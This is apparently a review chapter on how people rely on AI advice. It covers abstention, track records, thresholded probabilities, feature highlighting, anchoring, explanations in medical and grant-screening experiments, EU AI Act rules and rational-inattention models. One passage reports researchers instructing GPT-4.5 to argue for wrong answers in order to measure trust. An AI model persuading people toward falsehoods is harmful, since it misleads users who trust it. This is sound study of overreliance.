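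In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how an AI's abstention affects whether people accept its advice. The 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or deciding how to pay off debt. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds, but never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

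One group's system gave advice every time. The other group read that their system would give advice only when it was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available." For the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same conditions. Whenever the AI gave advice, it recommended a good option the participant had not chosen, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to it.

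The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 with the highest ratings, 53.3% accepted the later advice if the system had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

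Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice when their first answers were wrong. Among those who received constant advice, acceptance fell from 57% early on to 41% later. In the abstention group, it rose from 61% to 67%. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing advice with one's own view. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained, but the estimated effect of that reduction was only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. Participants also reported their effort only after finishing the tasks.

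Accepting advice more often did not always improve decisions, because someone who had already chosen one good option gained nothing by switching to the other. An exploratory analysis found that abstention made self-rated experts more accurate relative to the others. However, the system abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so people could learn nothing about a case from an abstention. In practice, a system might abstain because a question is difficult, and a person who understood this could take more care. Abstention should help most when the system withholds answers that the person could improve on, and when the person is experienced enough to decide without them.

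### Past results and repeated errors

People can also judge an adviser by its record, but ten cases are often too few to distinguish a system that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time. The first has about a 24% chance of getting at least nine of ten questions right, and the second has about a 26% chance of getting fewer than nine right.

Consistent failure is easier to recognise. If a person starts out thinking that every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a simple formula for the chance that the next answer will be right:

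(number right so far + 1) ÷ (number of answers so far + 2)

Suppose a user starts out treating every possible accuracy rate for an AI adviser as equally likely. After four wrong answers in a row, she should put the chance that its next answer is right at 1 in 6, or about 17%. If she had previously seen the adviser get eight out of ten right, the chance after the same four errors would be 9 in 16, or about 56%. Someone with good earlier experience of AI systems may therefore be reasonable to lose trust slowly.

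In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly trust fell. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

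When the assistant was always wrong, students adopted its answer in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. In the fifth, the assistant disagreed with students on a question they had been unsure about. It persuaded 61% of those who had seen it be wrong four times and 95% of those who had seen it be right four times. If students had switched at random, about 40% would have adopted its answer. So trust fell within a few conversations, but the assistant could still persuade students when they were unsure of their own answers.

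In the second experiment, students didn't learn the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no difference. It persuaded 89% of students after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that students had answered correctly and with about 95% confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it persuaded in conversation:

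| Assistant's earlier record | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 67% | 38% |
| Four wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The 67% figure shows that a good record can also do harm. Students had sound evidence that the assistant was reliable, and that evidence led most of them to abandon a correct answer. If an adviser's behaviour changes, trust based on its record will be misplaced until people notice the change.

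Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI was high from the start. In a fourth experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, participants followed the assistant in 83% of first-round disagreements, before it had any track record, and followed human advisers in 50%. Participants in the first experiment could tell that the always-wrong assistant made many errors. Although the researchers had told it to mislead them, they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations.

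An assistant instructed to argue for falsehoods is an extreme case, and most participants were students answering questions chosen for their difficulty. The dependence on feedback probably matters in other settings too, because people often ask for advice on things they can't check, and a career decision may take years to turn out well or badly. An assistant's track record is useful when people learn the right answers soon and the next question resembles the earlier ones.

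### Coarser signals

Even an accurate probability can lead to poor decisions if people give it the wrong weight. A system can report a probability for each option, which was one of the formats in Khanna and colleagues' experiment with medical students, or only whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Someone who reasons perfectly would never prefer the second format because it contains less information, but it can improve the decisions of people who reason imperfectly.

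Suppose a loan officer approves applicants who she thinks are more likely than not to repay. An AI system has all her information and more, so she should approve whenever it estimates the chance of repayment at above 50%. Instead, she averages its estimate with her own. If she estimates an applicant's chance at 35% and the AI estimates it at 60%, her average is 47.5%, and she wrongly refuses the loan. Now suppose the screen shows only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and she knows that such estimates average 75%. Her average becomes 55%, and she approves.

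The same format can cause errors with other applicants. If she puts an applicant at 20% and the AI's score is 85%, the exact score brings her to 52.5% and she correctly approves, but the coarser signal brings her to only 47.5% and she refuses. Whether the format helps overall depends on how many applicants of each kind there are.

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) compared loan decisions made without AI, with an AI's exact probability of repayment, and with a message about whether that probability was above 30%, 50% or 70%. The participants were 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. They judged 60 real applications from Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records showed whether each borrower had repaid on time, and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision.

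The 50% threshold produced the most accurate decisions. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher than with the exact probability and 6 points higher than without AI. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between the specialists' decisions and those of an ideal Bayesian. The specialists also decided about 7% faster than with the exact probability. The 30% and 70% thresholds gave worse results, so simplicity alone doesn't explain the improvement.

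The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a good loan earns G and a bad one loses L, a lender with only the AI's probability p should approve when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (L + G)

When a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, as in the experiment, the threshold is 50%. When it loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that a threshold set this way is close to the best one if small changes in it have little effect on who follows the message, and if the cases in which people follow the message are similar to the rest.

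Men gained nearly four times as much from AI assistance as women, although both did about equally well without it. Less experienced specialists gained more than more experienced ones. The researchers predict from their model that choosing a threshold for each specialist based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points of accuracy.

Dreyfuss and Hoong report, however, that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from coarsening the exact probability when online participants checked facts. The loan experiment also favoured coarsening, because the specialists' own readings added nothing to the AI's prediction. A doctor who knows about a cough that the AI's prediction doesn't account for may need to distinguish a 55% chance of cancer from a 95% chance, since the cough could change the decision in the first case but not the second. The evidence for a coarser signal is therefore strongest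 where people misjudge the exact number, have little information that the system lacks, and see a threshold that reflects how harmful each kind of error is.

### Choosing which facts to show

A system can also leave the prediction to the person and direct her attention to a few facts about the case. Guo and Spiess (2026) study this mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. In their model, an algorithm sees every feature of a case, such as everything in a job application, and shows the decision-maker a limited number of them. She can verify these facts and combine them with her private information, which is hard to do with a bare recommendation.

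A reader's conclusions depend on whether she considers why the algorithm chose the facts it shows her. Guo and Spiess call a reader naive if she takes those facts at face value and fills in the rest with her usual expectations. A sophisticated reader knows the rule for choosing facts and also learns from which ones are left out.

Suppose the average house is worth $300,000. Being renovated adds $50,000 and not being renovated subtracts $50,000. Having a garage adds $20,000 and not having one subtracts $20,000. Half of all houses have each feature, independently of the other, and the system can show only one feature. If it always shows whether the house is renovated, both kinds of reader will be wrong by $20,000, because neither knows about the garage.

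A cleverer rule shows the garage information only when the house is renovated, and otherwise shows that the house is not renovated. A sophisticated reader who sees the garage information can infer the renovation and value the house exactly, which lowers her average error to $10,000. A naive reader who sees the same information misses the renovation and is wrong by $50,000, which raises her average error to $35,000.

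Guo and Spiess prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large. They also show that the best rule for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable to find, while the best rule for naive readers is practical to compute if the number of facts shown is fixed. They therefore recommend designing for naive readers. Sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones under any rule, though they might do even better with one designed for them.

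One illustration of the approach uses data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. An algorithm selected up to ten characteristics for each home, adding whichever most improved the reader's estimate. This cut the simulated loss by more than half compared with showing the same characteristics for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 characteristics other than price, because a fact that is usually informative can mislead in an unusual case.

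The simulation had no human participants. Price was one of the 44 characteristics in the data, and the model assumes the algorithm has access to all of them, so the algorithm appears to have had the answer when it chose the facts. A real system would have to choose them using its own uncertain prediction. Highlighting is most promising when there are too many facts to read, the important ones differ from case to case, and people can take the selected facts at face value without being misled.

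### Advice before or after a first judgement

The timing of advice can change its effect because of anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a number the person has already considered. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, but the median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

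AI advice is usually relevant, so moving towards it isn't an error in itself. Anchoring is the part of that movement caused by seeing the AI's number before forming an estimate. Someone who forms her own estimate first can anchor on that instead.

In the earlier example, the city official's own evidence suggests 200 grant applications, while the AI forecasts 300. If the AI is much more accurate than she is and deserves a weight of 0.8, the best forecast is 280. If it is much less accurate and deserves a weight of 0.2, the best forecast is 220. We assume she starts from whichever number comes first and makes only 60% of the adjustment needed to reach the best forecast.

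| Best forecast | Final forecast if she sees the AI's 300 first | Final forecast if she forms her own 200 first |
|---|---|---|
| 280 | 288 | 248 |
| 220 | 252 | 212 |

She has the same information in both columns. She gets closer to the best forecast by seeing the advice first when the AI is better than she is, and by forming her own view first when the AI is worse.

Professionals showed a similar pattern in *Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so this step did not make them better at recognising its errors. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

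People are also less likely to be persuaded when they are more confident in their first answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, each extra 10 points of initial confidence was associated with 11% lower odds of persuasion in the first experiment and about 24% lower odds in the next two. These participants, like those in the abstention experiment, always answered before they received advice. People often consult a chatbot before they have formed a view, so such experiments may underestimate its influence on them.

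Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot answers in real conversations, summarises earlier experiments as showing that such designs may reduce overreliance but demand more effort. The effort is easiest to justify when a person has private information that she might overlook once she has seen the AI's answer. When the AI is much more accurate and she has no information that the AI lacks, answering first mainly anchors her on a less accurate estimate.

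## How explanations change reliance

A doctor who has recorded a diagnosis of pneumonia and then sees an AI system suggest cancer will want to know why. Many systems now give reasons for their recommendations. She can use those reasons to check the recommendation against what she knows about the patient, or she can let good-sounding reasons convince her that the system is right, without checking.

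### Checking reasons and being persuaded by them

In one question, Khanna and colleagues asked medical students which drug a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack should take to lower his blood fats. The AI assigned 70% to atorvastatin, a statin, and 30% to fenofibrate. Its explanation listed the man's test results, including a very high level of triglycerides (one type of blood fat), and the rule that statins come first for patients at very high risk.

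A student can check the test results against the question in seconds. But the recommendation depends on the rule about statins, and to catch a mistake in it, she needs to know whether that rule still holds when triglycerides are so high. Otherwise, she can only judge whether the paragraph sounds like competent medicine.

How much a competent-sounding paragraph is worth depends on how often wrong answers come with one. Suppose a system is right 73% of the time, and gives fluent reasons for 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with fluent reasons is right is:

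(0.73 × 0.90) ÷ (0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.30) = 0.657 ÷ 0.738 ≈ 0.89

Fluent reasons would then be good evidence, because they raise the chance that the answer is right from 73% to 89%. But if the system also gives fluent reasons for 90% of its wrong answers, the chance stays at 73%, and anyone reassured by them is making a mistake.

Khanna and colleagues argue that language models explain right and wrong answers equally fluently, because a model bases its explanation on its own reading of the case, whether or not that reading is correct. By contrast, Graeber, Roth and Schesch reported in 2024 that when people explained their answers to financial questions to one another, the explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones, mainly because people gave richer explanations for correct answers. Someone who has learned to judge human advisers by how well they explain themselves may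 make the mistake of judging a language model the same way.

### Medical students with GPT-4o

Khanna and colleagues recruited 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each answered 15 prescribing questions, making 3,855 decisions in all. Beforehand, the students got 61.7% right on a ten-question test, compared with GPT-4o's 73.4% on the full bank of 817 questions.

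For each question, students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. They predicted how much the AI's advice would sharpen their view, then saw the advice and divided the points again. They earned more when they put more points on the correct drug. The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 64 or 65. Half the students saw a single recommended drug, and the other half saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Within each half, one of the two groups also saw an explanation.

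The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a student finally gave to the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised it from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The AI was right about 73% of the time, so the overall effect was a gain:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

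Explanations changed accuracy mostly when the student and the AI disagreed. When the student's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, explanations raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3%. Explanations made little difference when both were right or both were wrong.

Many designers hope that showing probabilities will make people more careful. These are the students' accuracy figures for each format:

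| Format | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two options with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered students' belief in the correct drug by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more harmful, perhaps because a convincing explanation removes the doubt that a figure like 70% would otherwise leave. The evidence for this is weak. The 3.1-point drop was not statistically significant, and the standard errors are large enough that the difference between the two drops could be chance. Students who saw probabilities also had further to fall, because without an explanation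 they had almost twice as much belief in the correct drug as students who saw a single recommendation. With an explanation, they still did about as well as students who saw a single recommendation without one. Explanations therefore removed most of the protection that probabilities gave against wrong advice, but did not make probabilities worse than a single recommendation.

### The persuasiveness weight

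Khanna and colleagues model the effect by adding a persuasiveness weight to Bayes' rule. For a doctor choosing between diagnoses A and B, with an AI that is right 73% of the time and recommends B, the formula becomes:

belief in B = P(B) × 0.73 × exp(λq) ÷ [P(B) × 0.73 × exp(λq) + P(A) × 0.27]

Here q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the doctor. The weight exp(λq) equals 1 when λq is 0, which gives the ordinary Bayesian answer, and about 2.7 when λq is 1. The model assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong recommendations, so the weight increases the doctor's belief in both.

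When the AI was right and explained itself, students moved their beliefs as if it were 88.2% accurate. The doctor in the earlier example, who starts with 40% on cancer (B), should reach 64% after a recommendation of B. If she treats the system as 88% accurate, she gets:

(0.40 × 0.88) ÷ (0.40 × 0.88 + 0.60 × 0.12) = 0.352 ÷ 0.424 ≈ 0.83

A persuasiveness weight of about 2.7 produces this result. With equal stakes, she would have acted on B at 64%, so the extra confidence doesn't change her choice, though it may put her off ordering another test. The outcome is worse for a doctor who starts 80% sure of A. She should end at 40% for B and keep her diagnosis, but if she treats the system as 88% accurate, she ends at 65% and switches to B. Any doctor who starts between 73% and 88% sure of A would make the same mistaken switch.

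Explanations account for only part of this excess. Students who saw no explanation already treated the AI as 83.9% accurate when it was right, which would take the first doctor to about 78%. When the AI was wrong, students treated it as 75.8% accurate without an explanation and 79.2% accurate with one. Explanations therefore raised the AI's apparent accuracy by three or four points whether it was right or wrong. Students gave right advice a little more credit than wrong advice, by about eight points without explanations and nine with them, so the explanations hardly helped them distinguish the two.

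Explanations also made students more certain. The researchers measured certainty on a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly over the five drugs) to 1 (all points on one drug). After wrong advice, average certainty was 0.840 without an explanation and 0.886 with one, even though the students who read explanations were less accurate. Greater certainty after wrong advice gives a doctor less reason to ask a colleague.

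An exploratory analysis split students by how good and how confident their first answers were. Those with weak but confident first answers gained the most from explanations, a net 9.9 points. Those with good but hesitant first answers had a net loss of 0.7 points, because they lost 12.4 points from explanations when the AI was wrong. The groups were small and most of the interactions in the regressions were not significant, so the pattern needs testing again.

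The experiment has other limits. Exam questions contain all the relevant facts, so the students had no private information about a patient that might have helped them reject a wrong answer. They were also not yet doctors. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions also indicates that an explanation can sometimes do more harm than good. The size of the effects among the students is uncertain too. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues based on the same 3,855 decisions, reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong.

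The published version also values explanations at $1.82 billion a year worldwide, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. Multiplying those inputs by a 3.3-point gain gives about $180 billion, a hundred times the published figure, so the estimate is best ignored.

### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Many decisions depend on judgement and, unlike exam questions, have no answer key. MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, has to decide which of its many applicants deserve a closer look. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an early draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment there in which 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Screeners were randomly assigned to see no AI advice, the recommendation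 alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that they made 3,002 decisions in all.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes and summarises the newest version of the study, which reports that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions. Recommendations with a rationale did not, although screeners complied with them more. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so the study counts a decision as correct if it matched the verdict of a panel of four human experts, who can be wrong about an unusual idea.

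Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the same version, reports that screeners who never saw the AI's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. Those who saw them agreed about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Since adding a rationale barely changed the overall rate, it must have mattered mainly for particular kinds of recommendation. It made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject, and they turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

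Overall accuracy can stay the same despite a change like this. Suppose the experts would advance 40 of 100 proposals. A screener who wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly advances 15 agrees with them on 75. If written reasons make her stricter, she might wrongly reject 17 and wrongly advance only 8. She still agrees with the experts on 75, but the programme loses seven additional promising projects. At an early stage, the second result is worse, because a later round can remove a weak proposal but can't restore a rejected one. The researchers suggest that the same strictness could be useful in fraud detection, where missing a case may be worse than raising a false alarm.

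They attribute the pull towards rejection partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal is also easy to defend when the screen already shows an argument against it.

In the early draft, the rationale's effect depended on whether the AI's objection was factual or subjective. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners complied. When the grounds were subjective, screeners complied 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. Screeners can look up whether a proposal meets a factual requirement, but they have little to check an opinion against, so a fluent argument may carry more weight.

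The draft also used records of mouse clicks. Screeners who clicked more when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale. Engaging with the reasons may have exposed mistakes, or screeners who already disagreed may have gone looking for support.

The 2025 conference paper reports that screeners given AI recommendations, with or without reasons, did better than unaided screeners, while the newest version finds an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone. MIT Solve's *generative ai for philanthropic workflows whitepaper* reports that its AI tool halved screening time and that novice reviewers benefited most, so the findings on reasons should not be read as evidence against the advice itself.

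### Agreeing with the reasons or with the conclusion

People can accept a recommendation but reject the reasons for it. A parent deciding whether to take a promotion might agree with an AI that recommends turning it down, but dislike its argument that waiting will lead to a bigger offer. She might prefer an AI that starts from her concern for her children, even if it recommends taking the promotion because the extra money would help her look after them.

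*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which adviser people would choose in such cases. The researchers gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then eight everyday dilemmas in which two values conflicted. They treated the option usually favoured by a person's higher-rated value as her preferred decision. Three chatbots then replied to each dilemma. One matched her on both the decision and the reasons, another only on the decision, and the third only on the reasons.

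When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar problem, 40% of choices went to the one that matched only their reasons. The one that matched both their reasons and their decision got 31%, and the one that matched only their decision got 29%.

The closest comparison doesn't support the apparent preference for shared reasons. Participants showed no detectable preference between two chatbots that recommended the same option and differed only in their reasons. When two others argued from the same value and differed only in what they recommended, participants favoured, by 8.3 percentage points, the one that went against their supposed preference. They may have liked hearing a case for the other option in terms they cared about, or the questionnaire may have misjudged what they wanted. Someone who cares most about her family could still want the promotion, and the chatbots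 were not built around decisions that participants had stated themselves.

When participants considered giving the chatbots new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, they no longer favoured the one that shared only their reasons, and none of the three had a clear lead. They also declined all three more often, in 27% of choices about drafting a message and 38% of choices about letting a chatbot act for them, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult. An adviser that argues for the other side is useful to people who still make the decision themselves, but less attractive as a replacement for them.

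These are choices between advisers, so they don't show how far people would follow the advice. In the pension experiment described earlier, a paragraph of reasons had no detectable effect on the portfolios people chose. Together, the two experiments suggest that when there is no correct answer, reasons may affect whom people ask for advice more than what they do, but neither experiment measured both effects.

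### When checking costs less than doing the task

The medical students and the MIT Solve screeners could often test an AI's reasons only by working through the case themselves. Explanations have a better record when checking is cheap. A person gains from checking if:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong 27% of the time, a mistake costs $20, and checking catches every mistake. A check is then worth $5.40 on average. If a person can check only by redoing the task, which takes $8 worth of her time, she is better off following the AI without checking, though this may look careless. If an explanation lets her check in $1 worth of time, she is better off checking, and she will rely less on wrong advice.

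Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The main task was to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Finding a route through a hard maze is slow, but tracing one already drawn is quick, and a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall. On hard mazes, explanations that were easy to follow reduced overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone. Explanations that were harder to understand were less useful. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for getting the maze right, as the inequality predicts.

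Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation can do this. A person can verify the solution to a maze by following the route shown. But a loan officer can confirm every fact in the explanation of a repayment forecast and still not know whether the borrower will repay.

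Facts that are easy to confirm can even mislead. In the question about blood fats, a student who matches the test results to the explanation may feel she has checked the recommendation, although she hasn't checked the rule that leads from the results to the drug. A link to the treatment guideline's passage on triglycerides that high would help her more than a longer argument. An explanation also can't prompt her to check something it leaves out, such as a patient's cough when the AI was given only an X-ray.

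Later evidence is mixed. The ChatBench data suggested that people can sometimes catch a weak model's mistakes by reading its reasoning. Evaluative AI instead drops the recommendation and shows evidence for and against each option, leaving the person to weigh it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this did not improve decisions compared with no AI help or other kinds of AI support. People using it also took significantly longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation. The AI in that experiment may not have been good enough to help, since 44% of the people who worked without it outperformed it.

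That result matters for the MIT Solve researchers' proposal that systems give reasons both for accepting and for rejecting an application. This would at least keep the AI from arguing fluently for only one side. But a screener would have twice as much to read, and she would be no closer to knowing which argument is right unless one of them pointed to something she could quickly confirm.

### Explaining only some recommendations

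If explanations help when an AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, a designer might show them only when they are likely to help. If G is the gain from explaining a right recommendation and L the loss from explaining a wrong one, a rule of the same form as the earlier one for loans applies, and an explanation is worth showing when the chance that the AI is right is above L ÷ (L + G). For the medical students, G averaged 6.3 points and L averaged 4.9, so the threshold is 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or about 44%. On these averages, a system should explain any recommendation that is more likely right than wrong. If the chance is below 44%, the designer should ask whether to show the recommendation at all.

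The effect of explanations depended heavily on whether a student's first answer was right, which the averages don't show. When it was right, explanations added only 0.6 points if the AI was also right and subtracted 14.4 if the AI was wrong, so they help these students on balance only if the AI is right more than 96% of the time. For students whose first answer was wrong, that threshold is about 9%. The most useful information for a designer would therefore be whether the person's own answer is correct. A system that could determine this would have little need to persuade anyone, but at best it can make an estimate from the person's past results on similar questions.

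Khanna and colleagues used their data to calculate the effect of two rules for selective explanation, but did not test either on new participants. Under the first, the AI explains a recommendation only when its stated confidence is high. Under the second, it gives explanations only to students with below-average first answers. They report accuracy gains of 4.4 and 4.7 points, respectively, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything to everyone, and recommend that regulators allow selective explanation.

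The comparison appears to be mistaken because the reported gains are averages within the groups each rule covers, which are 52% of cases for the first rule and half the students for the second. The rest get no explanation and so gain nothing. Averaged over all cases, each rule yields about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining everything. The confidence rule is also weak because the AI's stated confidence barely predicted which answers were right. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases that passed the confidence test, compared with 73.4% overall.

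A better measure of confidence could make selective explanation work. If explanations appeared mostly with right answers, people would be justified in treating an explanation as evidence that the answer is right, as in the calculation above, where fluent reasons raised the chance of a right answer to 89%. Until a system has such a measure, the experiments support changing what explanations contain, so that people can check them, more than showing explanations selectively.

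### Legal duties to explain

Khanna and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the European Union's AI Act, which they say requires explanations for high-risk systems. Article 13 of the Act is less specific. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, help users interpret or explain its output. A provider could comply without attaching a persuasive paragraph to every recommendation. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, so an explanation that increases overreliance would fit poorly with the Act's aims.

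Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people subject to decisions based on certain high-risk systems. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, but generally not diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The experiments in this section measured how explanations affect the person making a decision, not the person subject to it, so they provide little evidence about Article 86. A bank can explain a refusal to an applicant without having shown the loan officer an argument for refusal before the decision.

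The high-risk duties, including Article 13, do not apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The starting date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different part of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the amending law postponed those too. Applicants may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86 in practice before December 2027.

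## How advice changes what people check

In most of the experiments described so far, people had a fixed set of facts and the researchers measured what they did with the advice. But a practising doctor can usually find out more by ordering a scan, reading old records or calling a colleague, and an AI system's suggested diagnosis affects whether she does. Even accurate advice that she understands perfectly can therefore make her final decision worse, by leading her to skip a check that would have given her information the advice didn't contain.

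### Belief, investigation and choice

Rational inattention models divide a decision into three steps. A person starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. She then decides how much to investigate and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Finally, she picks the option with the highest expected payoff. AI advice arrives before the investigation and changes her starting belief.

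The cost of an investigation depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, which for states with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is:

entropy = −(p₁ × ln p₁ + p₂ × ln p₂ + …)

A doctor who is split evenly between two diagnoses has an entropy of 0.69, and one who is 90% sure has an entropy of 0.33. A test that takes her from the first belief to the second removes 0.37 units. If each unit costs as much as one unit of payoff, the test costs 0.37. She chooses the investigation that maximises:

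net value = decision quality − cost of investigation

A patient or hospital sees decision quality, the expected payoff of the final choice, but the doctor also bears the effort of investigating. Chen and colleagues judge advice by decision quality because this effort is often private and hard for others to observe. To measure how well off the doctor is, an analyst has to subtract the effort. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) warns that treating information as given when people had to acquire it overstates how much they benefit from it. It also notes that these models need hard-to-verify assumptions about people's ability to acquire information. The examples below therefore show what can happen, but not how often it does.

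### A perfect signal that worsens treatment

Chen and colleagues give an example with three kinds of patient. Treatment helps severe patients a great deal and mild patients a little, but harms a third group for whom it is unsuitable. A doctor can treat or not treat, and not treating has a payoff of zero. If she treated everyone, the average payoff would be:

0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.2

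Without further information she would treat nobody. But investigating is worth the effort, and it leads her to treat most of the severe patients, some of the mild ones and very few of the unsuitable ones.

Now suppose an AI system tells her, with perfect accuracy, whether each patient is severe. She treats the severe patients without any tests. Each of the others has a one-third chance of being mild and a two-thirds chance of being unsuitable, and she sends them away untested. For 1,000 patients, the results are:

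| Condition | Patients | Payoff from treating each | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Unsuitable | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |

The AI finds the 14 severe patients she would have missed and spares the nine she would have harmed. But 133 mild patients lose a treatment that would have helped them, and their loss outweighs both gains. Decision quality falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient.

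The doctor stops testing because the AI has already identified the severe patients. Before the advice, a test could find severe patients, worth 3 each, as well as mild ones, worth 1 each. Now it can only separate the mild patients from a larger group that treatment would harm, which is not worth the effort. The effort she spends on investigation falls from 0.244 to zero, so her value net of that effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. She has reasoned correctly and is better off, but her patients are worse off on average.

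Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown. They prove that with entropy costs, advice never lowers net value, so whenever it harms the decision it must also save effort. With a different measure of uncertainty, they find a case where advice lowers both decision quality and net value. This can happen because the effort a test takes depends on the doctor's prior beliefs, and advice can make the same test take more effort.

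### Two states and three

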